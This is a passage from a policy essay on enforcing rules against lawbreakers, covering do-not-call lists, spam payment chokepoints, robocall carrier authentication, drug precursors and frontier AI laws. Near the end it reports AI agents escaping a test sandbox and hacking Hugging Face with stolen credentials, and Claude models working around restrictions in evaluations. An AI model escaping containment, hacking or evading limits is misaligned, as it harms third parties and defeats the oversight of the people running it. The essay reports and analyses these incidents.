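Most of the improvement must have come from firms that checked the list without much fear of punishment. Ofcom's *Measuring the effectiveness of the Telephone Preference Service* (2014) attributes many of the remaining calls to "rogue companies". By then the Information Commissioner's Office had fined only five companies for live sales calls, a total of £410,000. It could fine a company only for a serious breach that caused, or could cause, substantial damage or distress. The most common nuisance calls in the control group were about payment protection insurance claims, and 56% of its members received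 them in March. In the registered group these calls fell from 1.6 per person to 0.5, so many of the firms making them seem to have been using the list.

### Calls to unlisted households

The British trial measured how registering affected the people who registered. It could not show whether the total number of calls fell, because telemarketers who skipped those 391 people may have called others instead.

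This kind of displacement seems to have happened in the United States. *Privacy and Marketing Externalities* (Goh, Hui and Png, 2015) used the registry's staggered start to test for it. From 1 October 2003, telemarketers had to stop calling people who had registered by the end of August. Later registrants had to wait three months for protection. Once enforcement began, more of the people who had not yet registered signed up in markets where the first wave had been larger, as would be expected if telemarketers had shifted their calls to them. A 1% larger first wave was associated with 3.1% more registrations afterwards.

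In a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017), the researchers explain that the people who most disliked sales calls registered first, so those who remained were, on average, more willing to buy. Calls to unlisted households became more profitable, so telemarketers made more of them, and some of the people they called then joined the registry too. Hui (2014), in *Should we set up do not call for person-to-person calls?*, describes the registry as sorting consumers into those not interested in telemarketing offers and those who may be.

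The study counted registrations, not calls, so the extra calls are inferred. Neighbours telling each other about the registry could have produced a similar pattern. The researchers considered social influence and differences in local preferences, but concluded that a shift in calling explained their results better than either.

If this is right, the early surveys overstated the registry's benefit to the public, because some of the calls that registrants escaped went to other people. The calls moved towards people who were more likely to want them, and anyone who objected could join the list for free, so the rule was not perverse in Hirschman's sense. The firms responsible were obeying the law, which shows that law-abiding firms can cause displacement too.

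There are signs that lawful telemarketing eventually shrank. About 7,100 companies had paid for access to the registry by June 2004, compared with 2,259 in fiscal 2017 and between about 1,770 and 2,120 in every year from 2021 to 2025. This may mean that fewer firms now make cold calls, but mergers, a shift to specialist call centres or noncompliance could also have reduced the number of subscribers.

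### When calls became cheap and anonymous

The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) gave two reasons for the do-not-call registry's success. Most telemarketers were law-abiding businesses that cared about their reputations, and the few unscrupulous ones had reason to fear being caught. The phone company billed the caller for each call, so it kept a record of the calling number. The FTC also said that only the most sophisticated telemarketers could fake their caller ID without help from their phone company.

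Internet calling undermined the second reason. Voice over Internet Protocol (VoIP) carries phone calls as internet data, so a caller anywhere in the world can make huge numbers of them for very little money. Callers can also easily display a false number, including one that starts with the same digits as the recipient's so that the call looks local. Automatic diallers let them do all this without paying anyone to talk, by placing robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice.

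In Becker's terms, cheap calls raised the gain from breaking the rules, and false caller ID numbers lowered the chance of punishment. Complaints to the FTC about illegal robocalls rose from about 63,000 a month in late 2009 to more than 375,000 a month in fiscal 2017.

Identifiable firms also looked for ways around the registry. Lead generators collected phone numbers through web advertisements, coupons and cold calls, then sold them to sellers who claimed to have an existing relationship with the people they called. Other companies argued that filling in a sweepstakes form made someone a customer. The FTC rejected both arguments, and several companies paid civil penalties to settle its charges. These companies behaved like opportunists, and the FTC could act against them because it could find them.

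Since 2003, the FTC has sued 570 companies and 449 individuals over unwanted calls and collected nearly $400 million. Callers who operate abroad and use false numbers are harder to sue, so regulators have increasingly turned to the phone companies that carry their calls. In November 2026, for example, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*).

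Sales robocalls are illegal without the recipient's written permission, whether or not the number is on the registry, so it would be unfair to count their rise as a failure of the registry. The registry adds a ban on live sales calls to listed numbers. Someone already willing to break the robocall rule, and often to commit fraud, has no reason to check the registry.

### Fewer complaints but as many robocalls

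The registry held 258.5 million phone numbers at the end of September 2025. The latest annual edition of the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) gives the number of complaints in each fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | All complaints | Complaints about robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.01 million | 3.43 million |
| 2022 | 3.05 million | 1.84 million |
| 2023 | 2.12 million | 1.16 million |
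| 2024 | 2.09 million | 1.10 million |
| 2025 | 2.62 million | 1.60 million |

These figures count complaints, although the FTC announced them as a drop of about 48% in "unwanted calls" since 2021. Estimates of the number of robocalls from YouMail, a company that sells protection against them, have hardly changed. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports YouMail's estimate of 52.5 billion robocalls in 2025, after five years in which the annual total stayed between roughly 50 and 55 billion. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) gives a monthly total equivalent to about 51 billion a year.

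Many of these robocalls are lawful. YouMail classifies nearly 30 billion of the 2025 total, or about 57%, as unwanted telemarketing or scams. The rest include payment reminders and notifications, which people may want. Even some of the telemarketing may be legal, because companies can play recorded advertisements to people who have agreed in writing.

Complaints can fall while calls hold steady because hardly anyone complains. With 1.6 million robocall complaints and nearly 30 billion unwanted robocalls, there is about one complaint for every 19,000 calls. Complaints will drop if people get tired of reporting calls, or if phone companies block more calls before anyone answers. All the major phone companies now offer some form of call blocking.

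The FTC instead credits its strategy of pursuing "upstream players", the firms that help illegal callers. In the FTC's announcement of the 2024 figures, its consumer protection chief said this strategy was "showing clear signs of success". Complaints then rose by 26% in fiscal 2025. YouMail has a commercial interest in making the problem look large, but its finding that unwanted robocalls are still increasing is hard to reconcile with the idea that illegal callers have been giving up. More likely, blocking now protects people from more of the calls, much as filters did with spam.

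Neither series is strong evidence of whether the registry works. The closest measure is complaints about live callers, which the FTC accepts only from people whose numbers are on the list. These complaints fell from 1.10 million in 2021 to 0.80 million in 2025, while the list grew by about 6%. The drop is consistent with the registry still restraining ordinary sellers. But no one knows how many live calls people would get without it, and the British trial remains the best evidence on that question.

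### Why there is no do-not-email list

Congress hoped to repeat the registry's success with email, and the CAN-SPAM Act required the FTC to draw up a plan for a do-not-email list. The FTC (2004) advised against building one, because it would not reduce spam and might increase it.

The FTC expected spammers to ignore a do-not-spam list and also to take addresses from it. "Even worse, they'd use the registry as a source of valid" addresses, its chairman, Timothy Muris, said in InternetNews' *Do-Not-Spam List Great For Spammers* (2004). If spammers would only have ignored the list, it might still have been worth having, as the phone registry was.

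A list of working phone numbers is worth little to illegal callers, because phone numbers have ten digits and a machine can dial them in order until someone answers. Email addresses can be almost any string of characters, so most guesses fail. When a sender's messages keep bouncing, email providers block everything from that source, including messages to real addresses. A list of working addresses would solve this problem for spammers. The FTC calculated that 300 million addresses would sell for $3 million even at one cent each, and verified addresses reportedly sold for up to 50 cents.

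Companies that wanted to build the list proposed several safeguards, and the FTC, with the help of three computer scientists, explained why each would fail:

- **Central checking.** Marketers would send their mailing lists to the FTC, which would return them without the registered addresses. A spammer could compare the two versions and learn that every missing address was real.
- **Hashing.** The FTC would store each address as a scrambled code that nobody could turn back into the address. But anyone who already had an address, or guessed one, could scramble it in the same way and see whether it matched.
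- **Decoy addresses.** The FTC would plant secret addresses in the list and watch for spam. A spammer who submitted guesses would never hit a decoy, and if someone stole the whole list, the decoys would reveal the theft only after the damage was done.

Any do-not-email registry has to let honest marketers find out which addresses to avoid, and spammers can get the same information from it. As one email industry representative told the FTC, "you have to tell me who not to mail it to".

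Two other designs would have leaked less information. One was a list of whole domains, such as every address at a particular company, which would reveal nothing new because domain names are already public. The other was an approved forwarding service that would deliver marketers' messages only to unregistered people, without telling the marketers who they were. The FTC concluded that spammers would ignore the first and that the second could seriously disrupt email. It also doubted it could enforce any version, because spammers were hard to identify. One internet provider collected 45 million spam messages in 2003 and could link only 2.6 million of them to a person. It spent about 12,100 hours identifying 91 spammers well enough to sue or warn them. In telemarketing fraud cases, by contrast, the FTC could often identify the culprits without issuing any legal demands for information.

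The National Consumers League disagreed, arguing that heavy penalties would discourage misuse and that spammers would have little interest in people who had gone out of their way to refuse advertising. But penalties are a weak deterrent if spammers are anonymous, and spammers have little reason to skip uninterested people if sending another message costs almost nothing. Still, the FTC's forecast was never tested. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, found it convincing enough to say that if the FTC gave marketers such a list, it would urge its 42 million subscribers not to sign up.

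### When informing honest actors helps outlaws

A list like this can do harm only if it gives outlaws something they could not easily get elsewhere. When it does, the balance depends on how much of the nuisance comes from people who will obey. If compliant senders are responsible for a share *s* of unwanted messages and all of them stop, recipients end up worse off only if outlaws increase their own messages by more than

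*s* / (1 − *s*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of unwanted phone calls come from firms that will obey a do-not-call registry. Outlaws would have to make five times as many calls as before to cancel the benefit. If only 10% of unwanted email comes from firms that will obey a do-not-email list, outlaws would cancel the benefit by sending just 11% more. The phone registry would have been a good bet in 2003 even if it had helped outlaws a little, but a do-not-email list was a bad bet.

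AI rules that require disclosure face the same problem. A criminal learns very little from a published summary of a developer's safety tests. Publishing the exact prompts that made a model explain how to grow a pathogen would help other developers fix the same weakness, but also help anyone who wanted the pathogen. Developers could instead share the prompts privately, through a regulator or with one another, because there are only a few frontier developers and a regulator knows who they are. The FTC had no such option for email because it could not have told a spammer who submitted a mailing list for checking from an honest marketer.

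## Can a law reach outlaws through the businesses they depend on?

Spammers who ignored the CAN-SPAM Act still had to collect money from their customers, and robocallers who ignore the do-not-call rules still need a phone company to carry their calls. A law can require such businesses to turn outlaws away, but how well this works depends largely on how quickly an outlaw can find a replacement. Researchers have measured at least part of what happened when banks, phone carriers and chemical suppliers each came under this kind of pressure.

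### The banks behind spam

A spammer who advertises pills depends on a long chain of businesses. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed one email from October 2010 along that chain. A network of infected computers sent the email, and its link led to a Russian web address and a shop on a machine in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, the customer's money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

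To find out which link was hardest to replace, the researchers collected almost a billion web addresses from three months of spam and picked out the shops selling drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Most of these shops belonged to affiliate programmes, businesses that take payments and ship goods while independent spammers bring in customers for a commission. The researchers then placed more than 100 orders.

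Most of the chain was easy to replace. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised web addresses, but hundreds of others sold addresses too, some for less than a dollar each. Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hacked computers could host a shop. Suppliers of the goods also seemed plentiful.

Banks were much scarcer. To accept a card, a seller needs a merchant account at a bank that belongs to a card network such as Visa. The researchers obtained bank details for 76 of their purchases and report that 13 banks handled them, although a table in the paper lists 14. They also report that three banks served over 95% of the spam-advertised goods.

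Thirteen banks handled at least one of the researchers' purchases, but just three served the shops that accounted for 95% of the spam advertising. One bank in Azerbaijan accounted for more than 60%. These are shares of advertising, and the shares of sales could be different. The 95% figure also depends on the assumption that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, which the researchers' purchases mostly confirmed.

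Few banks would knowingly serve such sellers, and opening a new account took days or weeks. The researchers placed more orders over the next four months and found that many programmes had switched banks, but only one bank was new to the list. They suggested that American banks refuse card payments to the banks on the list. A few test purchases could update this blacklist faster than sellers could open new accounts.

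### Closing the merchant accounts

Card networks and brand owners soon tried something similar. American law has little hold over a bank in Azerbaijan, but the bank is bound by its contract with Visa. According to Krebs on Security (2012), these contracts forbid sales that are illegal in the buyer's country. A drug company could buy its own product from a rogue shop, see which account received the money and complain to the network. The bank then had to stop the sales or face rising fines, and could eventually lose the right to offer merchant accounts. The US government played a modest part, with a White House office helping brand owners and payment companies agree on a faster way to handle complaints.

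McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 affiliate programmes for about two years, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling pirated software. They attempted 676 orders, 429 of which went through, and obtained the details of about 170 complaints. With few exceptions, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then checked what happened to their next order with the same programme.

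| Next order after an account closed | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through at a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced many sellers to change banks, but the last row of the table suggests that a closure after a complaint was about as likely to be final as any other. Among drug sellers, no further order succeeded after 13% of the closures that followed a complaint, compared with 18% of the others. Among software sellers, the figures were 38% and 18%, but the 38% is only six of 16 accounts. The table includes only accounts that closed, so it can't show how many closures the complaints caused.

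The software sellers themselves provided better evidence that complaints could close a business. In November 2011 one large software company began complaining about every account it could find, including each new one the sellers opened. One programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all the pirated software programmes had shut, but at least two survived. They removed the company's products from their shops, so it no longer had grounds to complain.

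Neither study measured how far total sales fell. The closest estimate comes from Stefan Savage, a co-author of both, who wrote in the reader comments at Krebs on Security that sales drop "by an order of magnitude", to about a tenth, when a seller loses Visa and Mastercard. Savage had watched several programmes try bank transfers, PayPal and Bitcoin. But his estimate applies to sellers who lost card payments altogether, and most drug sellers did not.

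Sellers who found another bank could still lose money when their old account closed. Banks commonly held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller whose account closed over illegal sales could lose all the money withheld. Savage put the drug programmes' net revenue at 10 to 20% of gross. Losing a 10% holdback would wipe out at least half the net revenue on those sales, even if the seller opened a new account the same day. The table does not include this cost.

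### How the sellers adapted

Since every complaint began with a test purchase, many sellers tried to spot the testers. McCoy and colleagues found that some telephoned new customers and others demanded a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. These checks also drove away real customers. After one programme started asking for photo identification, a spammer who worked for it complained that only about 10% of his orders were completed.

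Other sellers replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions so that no brand owner could object. Many sellers also disguised what they sold. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business. In 2010 sellers coded close to 90% of the drug purchases correctly, but by 2012 they miscoded almost half, for example as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller ran its payments through a car rental agency in Spain. Banks close miscoded accounts quickly once they find out, and people can report these accounts without owning a trademark.

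Four years later, counterfeiters were still finding ways to take card payments, though pressure on payment processing had made their trade more expensive. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes specialist firms that obtained card payments for counterfeiters, screened out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. McCoy considered these firms essential to the counterfeiters' profits.

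It also worked only because the customers were ordinary shoppers who would not bother with an unfamiliar way to pay. The two exceptions Savage named were victims of ransomware (software that locks a computer until the owner pays), who are frightened enough to learn a new method, and people seeking addictive painkillers, who are determined enough.

### How carriers sign a call

Phone carriers are the equivalent gatekeepers for robocalls, but false caller ID makes it hard to tell which carrier let a call in. In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which led the FCC to require a system called STIR/SHAKEN on internet-based phone networks from June 2021. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, describes how it works:

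1. The carrier that puts a call onto the network decides how much it knows about the caller, and picks level A, B or C.
2. It writes the calling number, its own name and the level into a small digital record, signs the record with a certificate that identifies the carrier, and attaches it to the call.
3. The carriers in between pass the record along.
4. The recipient's carrier checks the signature, and can use the information when deciding whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

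| Level | What the signing carrier asserts |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the link to the number |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, as with a call arriving from abroad, or can't meet the criteria for A or B |

The system is meant to expose false numbers and put a carrier's name on each call, so that investigators know whom to ask about it. None of the levels means that a call is lawful, so a scammer who calls from his own number can properly receive an A.

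Many calls still arrive without a signature. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* puts the signed share at 54.8%, the highest recorded by TransNexus, which sells call-signing software. One reason is that older phone equipment can't carry the signature, so a call that crosses one old link loses it. Eight of the companies and other groups that commented to the FCC raised this problem, according to TransNexus' summary, *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

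A call's level gives some indication of whether it is a robocall. In TransNexus' August data, robocalls made up 1.6% of A-level calls, 3.8% of B-level calls and 7.8% of C-level calls. But carriers give so many calls an A that, by a rough calculation from these figures, about two in five signed robocalls have one. Some of those robocalls are lawful and may deserve the top level, but the FCC cites an industry filing that covers only illegal calls and reports that 48% of them have an A. The ten carriers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

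### Why carriers give bad calls good marks

Some levels are wrong for innocent reasons. A business may get its phone number from one company and place its calls through another, which can't easily check the number. Resellers may also stand between a carrier and the caller.

Other carriers don't try very hard to check that callers are entitled to the numbers they display. In 2024 the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given the top attestation level, an A, to 3,978 robocalls with a false caller ID and an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's word that it was entitled to use the numbers. Bank lobbyists examined 12,900 calls that impersonated the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B, the second-highest level.

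Smaller carriers seem to give wrong ratings more often. Transaction Network Services, which analyses calls for phone companies, found that in the first half of 2025 some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs. An invalid number can't belong to a customer, so all those ratings were wrong. In its 2025 triennial report to Congress, the FCC acknowledged that some ratings are improper and warned that they can lead carriers to block or label the wrong calls.

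Phone carriers earn money from the calls they carry, so a carrier that scrutinizes a customer may lose income, and the next carrier to handle the calls has the same incentive not to look closely. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that investigators had repeatedly traced scam calls to the provider SK Teleco, and that other carriers kept accepting its calls despite being told each time.

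### Removing a carrier from the network

Since 2021 the FCC has kept a public list of carriers called the Robocall Mitigation Database. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), it has over 11,000 entries, and a carrier may accept calls directly only from companies on it. If the FCC removes a company, other carriers must stop taking its calls. Removal is a much stronger penalty than a fine because even an owner with no assets can't ignore it.

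Illegal calls also seem concentrated in few enough carriers for removal to work. ZipDX, a telecoms firm, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls in its data, and 45 carriers for 90% of the problematic calls. But the owners of a removed carrier can cheaply set up another company and file another entry. ACA International, which represents debt collectors, complained that sanctioned companies keep coming back under new names, and the industry group that traces illegal calls has found sets of carriers that appear to be one business.

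The certificates that carriers use to sign calls could provide a second barrier. The phone industry runs the certificate system itself, through the STI-GA. STI-GA (2026) reports that FCC orders led it to remove and add many carriers in 2025. But it has permanently removed carriers on its own initiative only for failing to pay fees or report revenue. It told the FCC that carriers accused of giving improper levels had corrected the problem.

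In May 2026 the FCC proposed much more detailed know-your-customer rules between carriers. At present a carrier must take "reasonable and effective steps" to make sure that the companies sending it calls aren't using it for a high volume of illegal traffic. Under the FCC proposal, it would have to:

- collect each company's address, owners, former names and record of investigations;
- speak to at least one of the people in charge, and check that the address and the staff are real;
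- compare the details with those of other companies it serves, in case a banned carrier has returned;
- keep watching the company's calls, and refuse service if it is probably sending illegal ones.

These checks would make each new shell company more expensive to set up and put the burden on the carrier that receives the calls, which is often larger and has more to lose than the one that sends them. The proposal would be less effective against a carrier that sends illegal calls in short bursts or mixes them with lawful ones, and the FCC asked the public how to deal with both.

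### Did pursuing carriers reduce complaints?

The timing of the fall in complaints after 2021 makes it hard to assess the FTC's claim that pursuing "upstream players", including internet-based carriers, caused it. Two thirds of the fall between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2024 came in the first year, and the FCC's signing requirement and its database both started in the months just before that year began. Even if pressure on carriers reduced complaints, the totals don't show how much of the reduction came from the FTC's lawsuits and how much from the FCC's rules.

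The steady number of robocalls and the renewed rise in complaints in fiscal 2025 also count against the FTC's claim, since the authorities were still removing carriers that year. Some of the actions may have stopped particular callers. To find out, researchers would have to record the calls that entered through one carrier before the authorities removed it, then check whether the same messages came back through another. Records of traced calls might allow this. Until someone does it, the claim remains unproven, and any effect on the total number of calls has probably been small.

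### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

The strongest evidence that a chokepoint can reduce harm comes from the illegal drug trade. Producers make methamphetamine, a stimulant, from chemicals with lawful uses, including an ingredient in cold medicines. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of these chemicals, and Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the consequences in *The War on Drugs*.

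| Measure | Change after the disruption | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Complete within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions involving amphetamines | Fell by 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Nearly complete within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%. There was no sign of a substantial drop in violent or property crime.

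The producers were outlaws, yet the action halved the harm from their product for a while. They recovered by finding other sources of ingredients, but the people who stayed out of hospital in the meantime still benefited. If hospital admissions halved at once and then climbed steadily back to their old level over 18 months, the action prevented about as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months.

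Later attempts had less effect. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013), by Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, examined state laws that restricted sales of cold medicines containing methamphetamine ingredients. States passed these laws at different times, so the researchers could compare states that had one with states that did not yet. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but these small local laboratories were evidently easy to replace, because the researchers found no evidence that people used less of the drug.

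Much of the replacement came from Mexico, which then introduced its own controls. *Mexico's precursor chemical controls* (2013) found that a weaker form of methamphetamine became widespread in the United States afterwards, although the stronger form partly recovered in the West. In the Czech Republic, where production had been small-scale, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* links ingredient controls to a growing role for organised crime. Midgette and Reuter (2024) report that methamphetamine in the United States is now cheaper and more potent than it was in the early 1990s.

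The 1995 action had an unusually good target because supply was concentrated. *It's hard to change a market*, a post on the security specialist Adam Shostack's blog, quotes Dobkin and Nicosia's own warning that the success may be hard to repeat where supply is less concentrated. The success was probably also hard to repeat against the same producers, who had learned not to depend on a few suppliers.

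A more recent case may turn out to be larger. US deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs peaked at 76,000 in 2023 and had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, a 2026 paper in the journal *Science*, argues that a major supply disruption, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", contributed to the fall. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* disputes this, partly because earlier shortages soon ended. For example, after China banned carfentanil, a related drug, in 2017, US overdose deaths dipped slightly in 2018 but were climbing again by 2019.

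### When a chokepoint holds

The most obvious condition for success is that outlaws depend on only a few businesses, but it also matters how easily they can replace them. Three banks handled payments for 95% of the goods advertised in spam, and 25 phone carriers handled 80% of the illegal calls in one set of data. But a spammer needed days or weeks to replace a bank, and lost money in the process, whereas a robocaller can replace a carrier by setting up a new company.

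The time needed to find a replacement matters most when the authorities act quickly. Suppose that an outlaw operates for *t* days before a gatekeeper cuts it off, and then needs *r* days to find another. The share of time it spends out of business is

*r* / (*r* + *t*)

If a spammer needs two weeks to open a new account and each account lasts 30 days, the spammer can't take payments about a third of the time. If each account lasts a year, that falls to 4%. A robocaller who needs only two days to find a new carrier is unable to make calls about 6% of the time, even if each carrier lasts just 30 days. This may be why relentless complaints shut down the software sellers while occasional ones only inconvenienced the drug sellers.

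The formula assumes that outlaws have no backup suppliers. But one drug programme in the study by McCoy and colleagues kept accounts at four banks so that losing one would not stop its sales. Keeping backups costs more when suppliers are scarce.

Someone also has to be able to detect the misuse. A test purchase costs a few tens of dollars and shows exactly which account received the money, which is why sellers worked hard to detect test buyers. Investigators can also trace a phone call, but only if each carrier along the route answers their questions. A missing caller-ID signature slows the trace, and a false A-level attestation makes a bad call look legitimate. When ingredients pass through several resellers, the original supplier may not know where they end up.

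Finally, the gatekeeper must stand to lose more by serving outlaws than it earns from them. Drug sellers were a tiny part of Visa's business, and a bank that kept serving them risked fines and its place in the network. But illegal calls may be most of a small phone carrier's income. In Becker's terms, the carrier's gain is large and its chance of punishment is small, so it behaves like an opportunist. A carrier that exists only to bring in scam calls is itself an outlaw, and imposing a duty on it achieves nothing. The law has to reach further along the chain, to the first company with enough lawful business to fear losing it. Visa's rules reached the banks in this way, and the FCC's proposal would reach the carriers that accept other carriers' calls.

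Lawmakers can check these conditions before writing a rule, whether the product is a merchant account, an AI chip or a strand of DNA, but the conditions can change afterwards. In 1995 methamphetamine producers relied on a small number of suppliers, but they stopped relying on them within months.

### Lawful customers who are refused

Even a fairly accurate check can turn away more lawful customers than outlaws, because outlaws are usually a small minority. Suppose 45 of the 11,000 carriers in the FCC's database are bad, and a check catches 90% of them while wrongly rejecting 2% of the others. The check would remove about 40 bad carriers and about 220 lawful ones. The 90% and 2% rates are invented but not pessimistic.

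The lawful carriers' customers would suffer too. Convo, which provides a phone service for deaf people who use sign language interpreters, told the FCC that its users' calls may receive a C. Other carriers might then block those calls or label them as spam, which could in effect cut deaf callers off from the phone network. The FCC also asked whether carriers might use the new rules as an excuse to refuse service to competitors, and what safeguards would be needed for the personal information carriers collect.

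The measures in the other two cases also burdened law-abiding people and businesses. When Visa classified online drug sales as high-risk, the stricter terms applied to lawful pharmacies as well as rogue ones. State limits on cold medicines affected people who were only treating a cold.

The rules affect how many lawful customers a gatekeeper refuses. If it faces a fine for serving an outlaw and no penalty for refusing an honest customer, it will refuse anyone who looks suspicious. The FCC proposes to protect carriers from liability when they cut off another company for objectively reasonable causes. This would make carriers more willing to act, but it would also reduce their liability for cutting off a company by mistake. The proposal partly makes up for this by requiring carriers to give written reasons and five business days' notice before ending an existing service.

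Acting on evidence of actual misuse harms fewer honest businesses than screening by appearance. A brand owner who complained to Visa had already bought a counterfeit through the account they reported, so an honest shop was unlikely to lose its account by mistake. A carrier that rejects a new company because it has no website, or shares an address with other firms, has no evidence of misuse. But waiting for evidence means that some harm happens first. That is usually acceptable when the harm is a fake watch or a nuisance call, but it would not be for the ingredients of a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

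## Which AI safety goals depend on companies that can be made to comply?

When lawmakers can't reach the people doing the harm, they turn to intermediaries such as banks and phone carriers. They don't need an intermediary for some AI harms, because those harms start inside a company that has an office, assets and customers.

In July 2026, AI models escaped from a test at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they broke out of a sandbox, a testing environment that is supposed to be isolated. They then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers. According to the news site Mission Local, they were in effect trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 AI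 agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. KQED reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

One company in San Francisco owned the models, the test and the sandbox, and no criminal or hostile state took part. A rule on how to run such tests might therefore have prevented the attack even if every criminal ignored it. The same reasoning applies to misalignment in the most capable models, consumer products that hurt their users, and incidents that a developer keeps to itself. The futility objection is weakest in these cases because the law can reach the people who cause the harm. But a company that the law can reach may still not comply, and its compliance may not make anyone safer.

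### The duties in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't specify what standards the framework must contain, but it requires the company to follow whatever it has written (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The framework must also cover models that only the company's own employees use.

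New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers |
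| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | For the most capable models, test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity |

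The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Until 2028, the American laws mostly leave developers to check themselves. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written while that bill was before the legislature, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called its approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed the year before.

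*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet the Act's duties. The EU has postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as those in education and the courts, to December 2027 and August 2028.

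SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while the EU Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million. By Becker's reasoning, a $1 million fine would deter such a company only if breaking the rule gained it very little. SB 53 therefore has to rely mainly on developers' concern for their reputations and on other lawsuits that disclosure may make possible.

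### Accidents during testing and internal use

Of the problems that start inside AI companies, accidents are probably the easiest to reduce by law, because a developer can contain a model that it doesn't know how to align. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Any other developer could do the same without an advance in alignment research, though its tests would be less realistic.

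Frontier developers could do much more to monitor and restrain the models they test. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many of these developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models, or on written instructions to restrain them.

OpenAI asked for stricter rules a month after the hack, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards. A developer may promise such monitoring in its published framework, but SB 53 doesn't specify how much is enough.

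In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack. The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The suit alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, and asks the court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from these practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Whatever the court decides, the state could find the defendant, subpoena it and threaten something it values, none of which the FTC could do to most spammers.

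### Incidents that nobody has to report

A reporting law can require a developer to tell regulators about accidents it might prefer to keep quiet, if the law's definition of a reportable accident covers them. Jonathan Snow, an official at the California agency that receives SB 53 reports, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

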